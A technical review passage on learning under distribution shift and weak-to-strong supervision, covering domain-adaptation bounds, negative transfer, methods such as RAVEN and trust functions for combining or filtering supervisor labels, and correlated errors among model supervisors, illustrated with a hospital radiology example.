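An example with 2,000 points on a line shows that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough. The points alternate between the target and the source, and the correct answer for every source point is no. Two threshold models disagree only on the interval between their thresholds, and any interval contains almost the same number of source and target points. Half the divergence is therefore at most 0.001. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no point belongs to both distributions.

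Suppose the correct answer for every target point is no in one possible world and yes in another. An algorithm receives the same data in both. Any answer it gives for a target point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Because this is true for every sample, in at least one of the worlds the algorithm has at least an even chance of a target error of 50% or more, however large the samples are. The worlds differ in λ, which is 0 in the first and 0.999 in the second.

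The other theorem covers the combination of covariate shift and a small λ. Let the line run from 0 to 1, with source points spread evenly along it. Their correct answer is yes, except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is no. All the target points lie beyond 0.99, where they alternate with source points. Again the target answers could be all yes or all no:

- If they are yes, the model that always answers yes makes no target errors and is wrong on 2% of the source.
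- If they are no, the model with its threshold at 0.97 makes no target errors and is wrong on 1% of the source.

So λ is at most 0.02 in both worlds, but the algorithm still can't distinguish them. The divergence is large here because almost none of the source lies where the target is.

Ben-David's team use a variant of this example to show that reweighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, can increase the target error. In the variant, source and target points no longer alternate, and both fill the stretch beyond 0.99. Ordinary training chooses the threshold at 0.97, which has the lowest source error, and so answers no on the whole target. Reweighting gives all the weight to the source examples beyond 0.99, so the model learns to answer yes there. The data again look the same whether the correct target answers are yes or no. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if they are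 yes, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are no, which makes the shift conditional.

Real images arguably don't behave like alternating points, with the correct answer flipping between neighbours, so the theorems may not apply to them directly. The theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible task, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation often works in practice. But Ben-David and colleagues also point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely turn up in both samples. The data are then consistent with covariate shift however the labels differ between them. The hospital never receives the same scan from both machines, so it can't confirm the assumption by comparing answers to identical images.

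Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the difficulty persists under much stronger assumptions. Even if some model in a small class makes no target errors, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually inexpensive to collect. Unlabelled data can therefore help a great deal if something already links the target answers to the source answers.

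### Making the source and target look alike

Many adaptation methods are designed to remove the divergence by training a network to give source and target inputs the same distribution of internal representations, while keeping the source error low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where such a network matches the two distributions exactly and has zero source error, but gets every target answer wrong.

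The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is yes above −1/2. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is yes below 3/2. A model that answers yes between −1/2 and 3/2 is right on both, so λ is 0. Now let the representation z be

z = x + 1 for source inputs, z = x − 1 for target inputs

Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, and every measure of divergence between them is zero. But the correct source answer is now yes when z is above 1/2, and the correct target answer is yes when z is below 1/2. Whatever a model answers at a given z, it is right for one distribution and wrong for the other. Hence, for every model h that uses this representation,

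ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

A model that answers yes above 0.7 has a source error of 0.2 and a target error of 0.8. Lowering the source error to 0 raises the target error to 1. The representation has turned a covariate shift with λ = 0 into a conditional shift with λ = 1.

Mapping target inputs to z = 2 − x also matches the two distributions perfectly, but with this map the correct answer is yes above 1/2 for both, so a model with no source errors has no target errors. The source labels and unlabelled target inputs fit both maps equally well. A method can therefore have low divergence and low source error even if it has matched tumours on one scanner with healthy tissue on the other.

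Alignment also causes trouble when the answers have different frequencies in the source and target. Zhao's team prove a lower bound for this case using the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let Y_S and Y_T be the distributions of correct answers, and Z_S and Z_T the distributions of representations. If the answers are at least as far apart as the representations, then

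ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

Half the patients in the hospital ward have tumours, compared with one person in a hundred in the screening programme. The distance between these answer distributions is about 0.53. If the representations match perfectly, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.14.

Counting the errors directly gives a much higher minimum. If the representations match, the student answers "tumour" on the same share p of images in both places. It must then be wrong on at least |0.5 − p| of the ward's images and |p − 0.01| of the screening images, which add up to at least 0.49. The published bound is no help in the example with the two intervals, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Half the answers are yes in both distributions, so the bound is 0 although the errors add up to 1.

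Zhao's team also ran experiments with three collections of digit images, using a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns representations that prevent a classifier from telling source images from target images. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy peaked in fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to differences in how often each digit appears in the three collections. Similar declines occurred with artificially unbalanced datasets. Someone with only source labels would have had no reason to stop training at the peak.

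### The negative transfer gap

In all these examples, the source data may have done more harm than good. Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) showed early on that such harm can occur, in *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*. They collected 3,966 decisions by 21 people about whether to accept a meeting invitation, then trained a model to predict one person's decisions from a few of that person's examples and all of someone else's. The other person's data helped when the two people were similar and hurt when they were too different. Both effects faded as the number of examples from the target person rose from 2 to 32. This is close to the problem of a fallible supervisor, since two people may correctly give different answers to the same invitation.

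Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the idea into a definition. Let A(S, T) be the model that algorithm A produces from source data S and target data T, and A(∅, T) the model that it produces from the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

ε_T(A(S, T)) > ε_T(A(∅, T))

and the negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side. The algorithm must be the same on both sides. If one compared A with the best possible algorithm that uses only target data, the difference might be due to a poor algorithm and not to the source. If one took the best algorithm on both sides, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm is free to ignore the source.

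Wang's team identify three factors that determine the gap: the algorithm, the divergence between the source and target joint distributions of inputs and answers, and the amount of labelled target data. More target labels improve the model that uses no source data, which makes the source more likely to look harmful by comparison, but they also help an algorithm select which parts of the source to use.

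To test this, Wang's team altered the source data in two ways. With probability ε_x, they added noise to an image, for example by rotating it or scattering black and white pixels over it. Independently, with probability ε_y, they replaced its label with a random one. They then measured accuracy on clean target images. In one experiment, DANN learned from Amazon product photographs and had to recognise 31 kinds of office object in photographs from a digital SLR camera. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with ε_x and ε_y set equal. A positive number means the source data did harm.

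| Target training images with labels | ε_x = ε_y = 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

When half the target images were labelled, adding even the unaltered source data lowered accuracy. With no target labels, source data with 90% of its images and labels altered was still better than no source data.

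Because the two rates rise together, the table can't show whether the altered images or the altered labels caused the harm. Wang's team altered only the images in a smaller experiment, with webcam photographs as the source and SLR photographs as the target. With noise added to every source image and 30% of target images labelled, the gap for DANN was −6.5 points, so the source still helped. Altering 90% of both images and labels, with the same transfer and share of target labels, gave a gap of +8.2 points. Two other methods also showed no negative transfer when only the images changed. This suggests that wrong labels do more harm than altered images, but the webcam and SLR photographs are unusually similar, and no experiment altered labels alone. The wrong labels were also random. A supervisor's systematic errors would be harder for the student to average out, so these experiments may understate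 the harm.

The gap also depended on the algorithm. With 70% of images and labels altered and only a few labelled target images per category, the average gap over eight transfers ranged from +4.4 points for ADDA to −2.7 for GTA. ADDA aligns representations especially closely, while GTA generates images and also uses their labels. Wang's team suggest that better alignment can make negative transfer worse, which fits the example with the two intervals.

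Their remedy gives less weight to source examples whose combination of image and label looks unlike the target's. Adding it to DANN in the transfer from Amazon to SLR photographs raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 points when half the target images had labels. The improvement shrank to 9.4 points with 10% labelled, and to 0.1 points with none. *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), describes other methods with theoretical guarantees against negative transfer. One keeps the source model's predictions and learns a correction to them from target examples. It performs as well as training on the target alone when the source is unrelated, but it too requires target labels.

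### A student that already knows something

Bad labels can harm a pretrained student even when there are no target labels, and the top row of Wang's table is not evidence against this. With neither target labels nor source data, the network in that row recognised only 2.5% to 4.1% of the target images, about the same as random guessing among 31 categories. It had learned general visual features from other photographs, but its new final layer had not been trained on the categories, so almost any source improved on this baseline. A large language model or image model can often do the task before anyone trains it on the supervisor's labels, so bad labels can make it worse.

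Without target labels, DANN reached 76.2% accuracy with the unaltered source data and 40.9% when 30% of the source images and labels were altered. If the network had already recognised 60% of target images, that would have been 16.2 points below DANN's first result and 19.1 points above its second.

For a pretrained student, the baseline is the same model without the supervisor's labels, so the negative transfer gap measures label harm.

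Suppose a pretrained image model, prompted with whichever guideline is current, makes errors on 9% of the hospital's images. Training it on the radiologist's labels lowers its error rate to 2% under the old guideline, a gap of −7 points. After the guideline changes, the trained student's error rate is 12% and the prompted model's is still 9%, a gap of +3 points. The labels were useful before the change and are harmful after it, although the labels and images are the same. The PGR is 0 both before and after the change.

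Wang and colleagues require the same algorithm on both sides of the comparison, which is harder to arrange with a pretrained student. Training on the supervisor's labels also teaches the model the format of the answers and how often each answer occurs. If learning these lowers the error rate by five points and the supervisor's mistakes raise it by three, the trained student beats the prompted model by two points, and the harm from the mistakes doesn't show up in the comparison. A better control would be the same model trained in the same way on a small set of correct labels.

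### Bounds that estimate both kinds of shift

The joint error λ doesn't measure how far the correct answers have changed, because it also depends on what the class of models can represent. Zhao's team therefore proved an upper bound that replaces λ with the labelling difference from Theorem 1. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a flaw in this term. A target input that never occurs in the source has no source answer.

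The example with the two intervals illustrates the flaw. Zhao's team calculate a difference of 1/2 between the original source and target answers by extending the source rule "yes above −1/2" to the target inputs, which lie between 1 and 2. But the rule "yes between −1/2 and 3/2" fits the source data equally well, because all the source inputs are below 0, and extending it instead would make the difference 0.

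Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing answers to different but nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so as to keep the average distance within pairs small. A small penalty, with weight β, makes the best pairing unique. Their bound uses two averages over the pairs:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h · L′ · (distance between inputs) + L · (distance between answers)

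Here L_h limits how fast the student's output can change as the input changes. L′ limits how fast the loss can change with the student's output, and L limits how fast it can change with the correct answer. If the loss is the absolute difference, L′ and L are both 1. After the guideline change, with β = 0, each image pairs with an identical one, so the distance between inputs is 0. The distance between answers is 0.10, and the bound is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which is again exact.

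In a revised version, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), Chen and Xia test the bound on real data. One task was to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, using 60 enzyme families as the source and another 120 as targets. For most targets, the estimated bound was slightly above the measured error. Most of the shift was conditional, and they suggest this is why thousands of contestants had struggled with the same data in a public competition. On PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

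These estimates require correct target labels, because the distance between answers is an average of differences between source labels and target labels. The hospital would therefore have to supply the correct answers for a sample of new images. If it supplied the radiologist's labels for both the old and new images, the calculation would still run, but the distance between answers would be zero. The student copies those labels, so its source error would also be zero. The bound would then be zero, although the true error rate is 12%.

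Random errors distort the estimate in the other direction. If 5% of labels in each set are wrong at random, about 9.5% of pairs will have different labels even when the correct answers agree. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is limited by how unpredictable the labels are, so it is small for a consistent supervisor. If that supervisor applied an outdated standard, the estimate would have little of this bias but would still be misleading.

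Someone who has correct labels for a random sample of target inputs can also measure the student's error directly. With 500 such labels, the hospital would estimate the 12% error rate to within about three percentage points. But the bound also separates the two kinds of shift, which call for different responses. If the images have changed, the hospital may need to label more of the new kind. If the answers have changed, labelling more images by the old standard would make things worse. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) also uses labelled data from both source and target, to look for the few input features that account for a change in the answers. In the hospital, a successful search would identify the nodules.

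The covariate part of the bound is also hard to apply in practice because L_h is difficult to calculate for a large neural network. Chen and Xia therefore usually apply the bound only to the last layer and treat the network's representation as the input. The earlier layers may already have created a conditional shift, as the example with the two intervals shows. The estimate can detect this shift, but only because it uses target labels.

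### Checking the supervisor's standard

Unlabelled data can't reveal a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) contains a short proof. Any sample of unlabelled images has the same probability under the old and new labelling rules, so no method that uses only those images can determine which rule applies.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a test of a shift detector for models that work with tables of data. The detector uses only unlabelled inputs. When the experimenters changed how common each answer was, accuracy barely moved, but the detector responded wherever the inputs had changed noticeably. When they swapped the correct answers around and left the inputs alone, accuracy collapsed, but the detector performed no better than it did with no shift. It could not have detected the swap, because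 its data were identical before and after. Still, the test shows that an alarm based on inputs can respond to a harmless shift and miss a very harmful one.

Inspecting the student's reasons doesn't reveal the change either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions, and includes an example where this fails. If the model and the distribution of inputs stay the same, so does the distribution of contributions, even if the correct answers change. The student's confidence and its rate of agreement with the radiologist also stay the same.

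Some methods offer guarantees without target labels, but they all assume a link between old and new answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several such assumptions, including covariate shift and a change only in how common each answer is. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows a broader family of shifts, but requires conditions under which only one set of target answers fits the data. If a supervisor's standard has become outdated, the first two assumptions fail, and no unlabelled data would reveal it.

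The hospital can find out by being told that the guideline has changed, which takes almost no effort and is more informative than any number of unlabelled scans. Otherwise it needs some images labelled under the current standard. With 100 randomly chosen images, it should expect about 2 errors if nothing has changed and about 12 if the nodules no longer need a biopsy. If it raises an alarm at six or more errors, it will miss the change about 1.5% of the time and raise a false alarm about equally often. Unlabelled images can make this check more sensitive. In simulations for *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), adding them to a small labelled sample made a test for conditional shift noticeably better at detecting a real change.

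A random check works poorly if the change affects only a rare kind of image. If the nodules appeared on 0.5% of images, the hospital would need correct answers for about 600 randomly chosen images to have a 95% chance of including even one with nodules. It could save effort by choosing images where the new guideline is most likely to differ from the old one, but this requires some idea of what has changed.

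The correct answers must also come from someone other than the supervisor, or at least from a different standard. If the hospital asks the same radiologist to check the student's work by the old guideline, the radiologist will approve every unnecessary referral. Biopsy results would show that the nodules are harmless. Many tasks that AI developers give to human raters, such as judging which of two essays is better, have no equivalent of a biopsy, so the check depends on finding raters with a more reliable standard than the one that produced the original labels.

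## A supervisor that labels inputs it was not trained on

A change of guideline makes the radiologist's standard wrong, whereas a new scanner can leave the standard right but make the radiologist worse at applying it. If the radiologist labels images from the new scanner and the hospital then uses the student on that scanner, the student faces no shift between training and use, so any harm from the change of scanner comes through the labels. Jeon and colleagues set up all their experiments this way.

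### Corrupted photographs

In the first experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It labelled images from ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of photographs with 19 types of corruption. The student was a ResNet-50, a more capable network that had learned general visual features without labels through a method called DINO.

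The PGR was 74% without corruption and always below 45% with it. It was negative for four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), three kinds of blur (glass, motion and zoom), and frost, snow, fog and spatter.

The count of 11 failures comes from averaging the results of two versions of the experiment. Six types had a negative PGR when the team used AlexNet as it was, and 14 did when they retrained its last layer with five random seeds. The entry for fog also looks like a mistake, since the published accuracies show the student slightly ahead of its supervisor there. If those accuracies are right, the average PGR for fog is positive and the count falls to 10.

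The table gives accuracies in per cent from the version with retrained supervisors.

| Corruption | Supervisor | Student | Same student, correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 4.7 | 3.9 | 40.1 | −2.2 |
| Contrast | 8.4 | 8.5 | 52.4 | 0.2 |
| Glass blur | 9.6 | 7.8 | 31.8 | −7.8 |
| Zoom blur | 16.0 | 14.7 | 40.6 | −5.4 |
| Spatter | 22.7 | 21.9 | 48.9 | −3.2 |
| Brightness | 40.6 | 43.7 | 58.9 | 16.9 |

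The student never fell more than two points below its supervisor, and the supervisor's own loss of accuracy was a much bigger problem. The supervisor, AlexNet, labeled about 55% of ordinary photographs correctly but fewer than 5% of those with Gaussian noise. With correct labels, the student would have reached 40% on the noisy photographs.

### Cameras, hospitals, exams and preferences

The other experiments used shifts that occur in practice. Three used datasets from WILDS, a collection for studying such shifts: animal photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and satellite images from later years (FMoW). AlexNet was again the supervisor, and the student was a DINO vision transformer. A fourth experiment used Amazon reviews by new reviewers.

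For medical questions, a small language model learned from Indian medical exams and then labelled American exam questions for Meditron-70B, a large medical model. In the last experiment, the supervisor learned which of two chatbot answers people find more helpful, then judged which of two answers was less harmful. The score for that experiment is how often GPT-4o preferred the student's answers after training to those before it. All other scores are accuracies in per cent.

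| Task | Supervisor | Plain student | Three supervisors, equal weights | RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Amazon reviews (Llama models) | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Indian to American exams | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

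RAVEN is the team's own method for combining several supervisors. The team reports that it beats the best alternative by 55% on images, 57% on text and 33% on preferences, but these are relative increases in PGR. On images, for example, PGR rose from 10.4% to 16.1%. RAVEN was 1.5 to 3.4 points more accurate than equal weights, and its students were still 24 to 42 points less accurate than students trained on correct labels. On the American exams, RAVEN beat the plain student by less than 0.2 points. The supervisor there was right on only 25.7% of multiple-choice questions, not far above guessing, so students could learn little from its labels.

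The plain student beat its supervisor on every task in the table except FMoW, where it was half a point worse. On preferences, it scored almost the same as a student whose supervisor had learned about harmlessness directly, which scored 61.5. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, because the students in the shifted experiment had three times as much training data.

The failure was larger when the team trained each supervisor on a different set of camera locations. These supervisors were right on 53.8% of the new images on average, while the plain student was right on only 48.4%.

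### Why supervisors disagree more on unfamiliar inputs

On each WILDS dataset, Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random seeds. The supervisors' accuracies varied much more on shifted data than on familiar data. Those in the main experiment had accuracies within two points of each other on familiar validation images, but the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.6 points on images from new camera locations and 5.2 points on images from the new hospital.

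A likely reason is that training only forces models to agree on labeled inputs. Many rules fit the source data equally well, and the random seed can determine which one a model learns. These rules give different answers on the target data. The HΔH-divergence measures this increase in disagreement for the pair of models in a class for which it is largest.

Disagreement also reveals something about errors without any correct labels. For two supervisors and yes-or-no answers,

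disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and b is the share of inputs on which both are wrong. If two radiologists disagree on 30% of images from the new scanner, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. But the reverse inference fails. If they never disagree, their error rates are equal and could be anything, since every error might be shared.

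### How RAVEN chooses whom to believe

RAVEN tries to exploit these differences by finding the supervisor that copes best with the shift. It works as follows:

1. Train several supervisors on the source, usually three, and have each one give a probability for every possible answer to each target input.
2. Find the inputs on which all the supervisors have the same top answer. Train only the student's last layer on these, giving each supervisor equal weight. This warm-up lasts for between 10% and 50% of training.
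3. Move on to all the target inputs. For each batch, average the supervisors' probabilities using the current weights, and adjust the student to predict that average better.
4. In the same step, adjust the weights to reduce the student's loss, keeping them positive and making them add up to 1. Repeat until training converges.

The loss in the last two steps is

L = Σ θᵢ · Cᵢ

where θᵢ is the weight of supervisor i and Cᵢ is the student's average loss against that supervisor's labels. Suppose the student's losses against three radiologists are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, L is 0.67, and it falls to 0.4 if all the weight goes to the first radiologist. The method therefore favours the supervisor whose labels the student already predicts best. An untrained student would favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble it, which is why the warm-up is necessary.

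In most runs, the best supervisor ended up with the highest weight. RAVEN's average accuracy on the three image tasks was 52.0%, compared with 51.7% for a student that learned only from the best supervisor, which can't be identified without correct labels. However, much of RAVEN's advantage comes simply from having three supervisors. Weighting them equally raised accuracy from 46.8% to 49.8%, and the warm-up and learned weights together added another 2.2 points. RAVEN was also less likely to identify the best supervisor when the supervisors' accuracies differed more, which is when choosing correctly matters most.

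On ImageNet-C, RAVEN's students beat their supervisors on 17 of the 19 corruptions, but by less than a point on 14 of those. With Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 4.7% to 4.9%. If all the supervisors are nearly always wrong, no way of weighting them will help much.

### When agreement is a bad guide

Jeon and colleagues explain RAVEN's success with a short theoretical argument. The argument assumes that the supervisors' combined predictions are already close to those of the best supervisor, and this assumption is false if most of the supervisors make the same error.

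Suppose two of three radiologists mistake the bright band on the new scanner's images for a tumour, and the third reads it correctly. All three agree only on images without the band, so the warm-up uses just those. When training moves on to all the images, two-thirds of the equally weighted labels for images with the band are "tumour". Once the student predicts "tumour" with probability two-thirds on these images, its loss is 0.41 against each mistaken radiologist and 1.10 against the correct one, so RAVEN reduces the correct radiologist's weight. RAVEN could still succeed if the student's pretrained features already placed images with the band among the healthy ones, so that the student at first kept predicting "healthy" despite the majority's labels.

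If all three make the mistake, the images with the band even count as easy examples. Li and Cai show why supervisors' labels alone can't expose an error they all share. If the correct answer for an input changes and the labels don't, every supervisor's error changes by the same amount, but the differences between supervisors stay the same. Li and Cai describe two hypothetical worlds with identical unlabelled data. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Choosing between them requires some correct labels, though perhaps not many. Finding the best weights for three supervisors requires estimating at most two unknown numbers, however complex the student is.

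Shared errors are common among language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. For claims that are false, the rate at which both models accept them is

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent, but it can be as high as 5%. Among 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that both members of a pair accepted were false.

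Picking supervisors from different model families helped little. It lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgements. A better check is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

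Adding more supervisors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. More capable supervisors may make the problem worse. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

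*DC-W2S* (2026), a method for training models that check reasoning in biology, measures whether the supervisors agree on similar inputs as well as on the input itself. This could catch an isolated error, but a systematic error occurs on similar inputs too. If all the radiologists misread the band, they agree on each image that shows it and on similar images.

### How matching passes on a bias, and a proposed correction

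Even a single supervisor can have a bias that more data won't remove. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) analyses a supervisor that learns from labelled source data and then labels target inputs for a student under covariate shift.

Suppose a supervisor estimates the size of tumours from images but recovers only 80% of any pattern in its training data, so it estimates a 10 mm tumour at 8 mm. A student trained to match its outputs also learns to estimate 8 mm, however many images it trains on.

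Yamamoto and Wainwright propose fitting the supervisor to the student's errors, or residuals, instead of to the answers:

1. On the labelled source data, calculate how far the student's predictions are from the correct answers.
2. Train the supervisor to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. Use the supervisor to predict the student's errors on the target inputs.
4. Correct the student's target predictions by these amounts, refit the student to the result, and repeat.

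If the student starts at 8 mm, its error is 2 mm. The cautious supervisor recovers 80% of that error, or 1.6 mm, so the student's next estimate is 9.6 mm, and the one after that is 9.92 mm. The bias now affects only what remains to be learned, so it shrinks with each round. But if the supervisor recovered none of a pattern, the error in that pattern would never shrink.

They prove that the two approaches can differ sharply for kernel ridge regression, a standard method of fitting smooth curves. If the supervisor smooths too heavily by a fixed amount, the worst-case error of a student that matches it stays above a constant, whatever the sample size and however one tunes the student. With the correction, the error falls in proportion to

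(1/n)^(2β/(2α+1))

where n is the number of source examples. No method that uses the same data can have a faster rate. The numbers α and β describe how quickly variation in the data falls off from simple patterns to intricate ones, on the source and target respectively. If both are 1, a thousand times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100. If β is larger than α, source labels are even more useful than the same number of target labels would be, so a covariate shift can help.

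Tests with photographs gave a milder result. The team trained small supervisor networks on ImageNette, ten easy categories from ImageNet, and used corrupted versions of the photographs as the target. Plain matching had slightly lower loss than the correction when the corruption was weak, but the correction did better when it was strong. With one of the two corruptions shown, students of the more biased supervisor got most of the benefit.

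The correction requires correct source labels and a supervisor that can be retrained on residuals. A radiologist can't easily learn to predict a student's errors, though a model trained on biopsy results could. If the source labels came from a radiologist who always misreads the band, a student that made the same mistake would appear to have no errors there, and the method would not correct it.

### Learning when to believe the supervisor

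Another option is to discard labels that are likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, the supervisor is a language model that first answers each question in a labelled source dataset. A small network learns to predict whether each answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the answer. The supervisor then labels the target inputs, the network scores each label, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

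One measure of the scores' quality is how often a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5. After training on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the network averaged 0.92 on five other multiple-choice datasets. A network trained on chess puzzles reached only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. The ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones therefore carried over to new questions in the same format but hardly at all to a new kind of task.

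The next table shows the average accuracy of two students, OLMo2-13B and Qwen3-8B, on the five datasets. OLMo2-13B's small supervisor answered 43.1% of questions correctly, and Qwen3-8B's answered 52.6% correctly.

| Labels for training | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Random choice of the supervisor's labels | 74.7 | 83.8 |
| Labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 82.9 |
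| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9 | 84.9 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 85.2 |

Trust scores brought both students close to their results with correct labels. Selecting labels by agreement helped OLMo2-13B but was worse than selecting them at random for Qwen3-8B and for the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen students.

Filtering labels by trust score also helped in a test on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.8% of problems before training, and its supervisor, Gemma 3-1B, solved 43.5%. After training on unfiltered labels, the student solved 43.0%, about half a point below its supervisor (the student shortfall) and 2.8 points below its own score before training (the label harm). Training on the labels to which the supervisor gave the highest probability lowered the score further, to 41.3%. With trust scores from a network that had learned on easier problems, the student solved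 51.1%, compared with 51.7% after training on correct labels.

In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used the correct target answers, which a real user would lack, to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. They also describe a way to set the cut-off with a small set of correct target labels, which kept only 16% of the data in an example with a limit of 10% wrong labels. The scores reflect the standard used for the source labels, so if the guideline changed, they would favour answers that were correct under the old one. The method also needs access to activations, which a human supervisor doesn't have.

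### What the bounds predict about these results

The classical bounds correctly allow for supervisor decline. AlexNet's error rate on the target can exceed its source error by as much as half the divergence plus λ, and in these experiments it often rose steeply. But the bounds don't predict whether the student will do better or worse than AlexNet. The triangle inequality limits how far the student can fall behind its supervisor, just as it limits how far the student can pull ahead:

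ε_T(h, f) ≤ ε_T(g, f) + ε_T(h, g)

The student's error therefore differs from the supervisor's by at most the rate at which they disagree. If AlexNet is wrong on 77% of images with spatter and the student disagrees with it on 10%, the student's error is between 67% and 87%, so the PGR could be positive or negative.

The size of the supervisor's decline also isn't enough to tell whether the student will match it. Low contrast hurt AlexNet, the supervisor, much more than spatter did, but the student matched AlexNet on low-contrast images and fell below it on images with spatter.

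For a linear student fitted by least squares, Li and Cai give an exact condition. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the supervisor's squared error splits into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out. The student also has an error of its own, A, which would remain even with correct labels. Hence

student's error − supervisor's error = A − filtered part

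Suppose the supervisor's error is 10 and A is 2. If the student filters out 3 of that error, its own error is 10 − 3 + 2 = 9. If it filters out only 1, its error is 10 − 1 + 2 = 11, which is worse than the supervisor's. A shift can therefore cause a shortfall by making the supervisor's mistakes easier for the student to learn, or by making the task harder for the student.

The condition doesn't strictly apply to image classifiers, but the results for ImageNet-C fit it in part. Glass blur had the lowest accuracy with correct labels, which corresponds to the largest A, and also the most negative PGR. Defocus blur fits less well. The student's accuracy with correct labels was about 40% on defocus blur, similar to zoom blur, but the PGR for defocus blur was slightly positive. This may be because the two blurs differ in which of AlexNet's mistakes the student could learn, but the published accuracies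 don't show that.

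## Minority groups that are rarer or commoner in the student's data

A supervisor can mislead a student even when no blur or snow makes the photographs harder to classify. This can happen when the student's images contain the same kinds of scene as the supervisor's training data, but in different proportions.

Cows are usually photographed in pastures and camels in deserts. A classifier trained on such photographs can do well by relying on the background, but it may then label a cow on sand as a camel. The correlation between background and answer is called spurious because the background predicts the answer in the training data without determining it. Photographs with the usual background form the majority group, and those with an unusual one form the minority group.

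Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, use this example to study when a student outperforms its supervisor. Their theory involves three fractions:

- η_ℓ is the minority share of the labelled images that train the supervisor.
- η_u is the minority share of the unlabelled images that the supervisor labels for the student.
- η_t is the minority share of the test images.

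The background doesn't affect whether an animal is a cow, so a difference between these fractions is a covariate shift. The shift occurs before labelling if η_u differs from η_ℓ, and after labelling if η_t differs from η_u.

### Two error formulas

In the theory, the answers are numbers, and both models are linear. Training only sets the weights on each model's fixed features, which come from pretraining. Core features describe the animal and determine the correct answer. Group features indicate whether the background is typical. Both models also use combinations of the two, such as "hump on a typical background", but the student needs no more of these than the supervisor.

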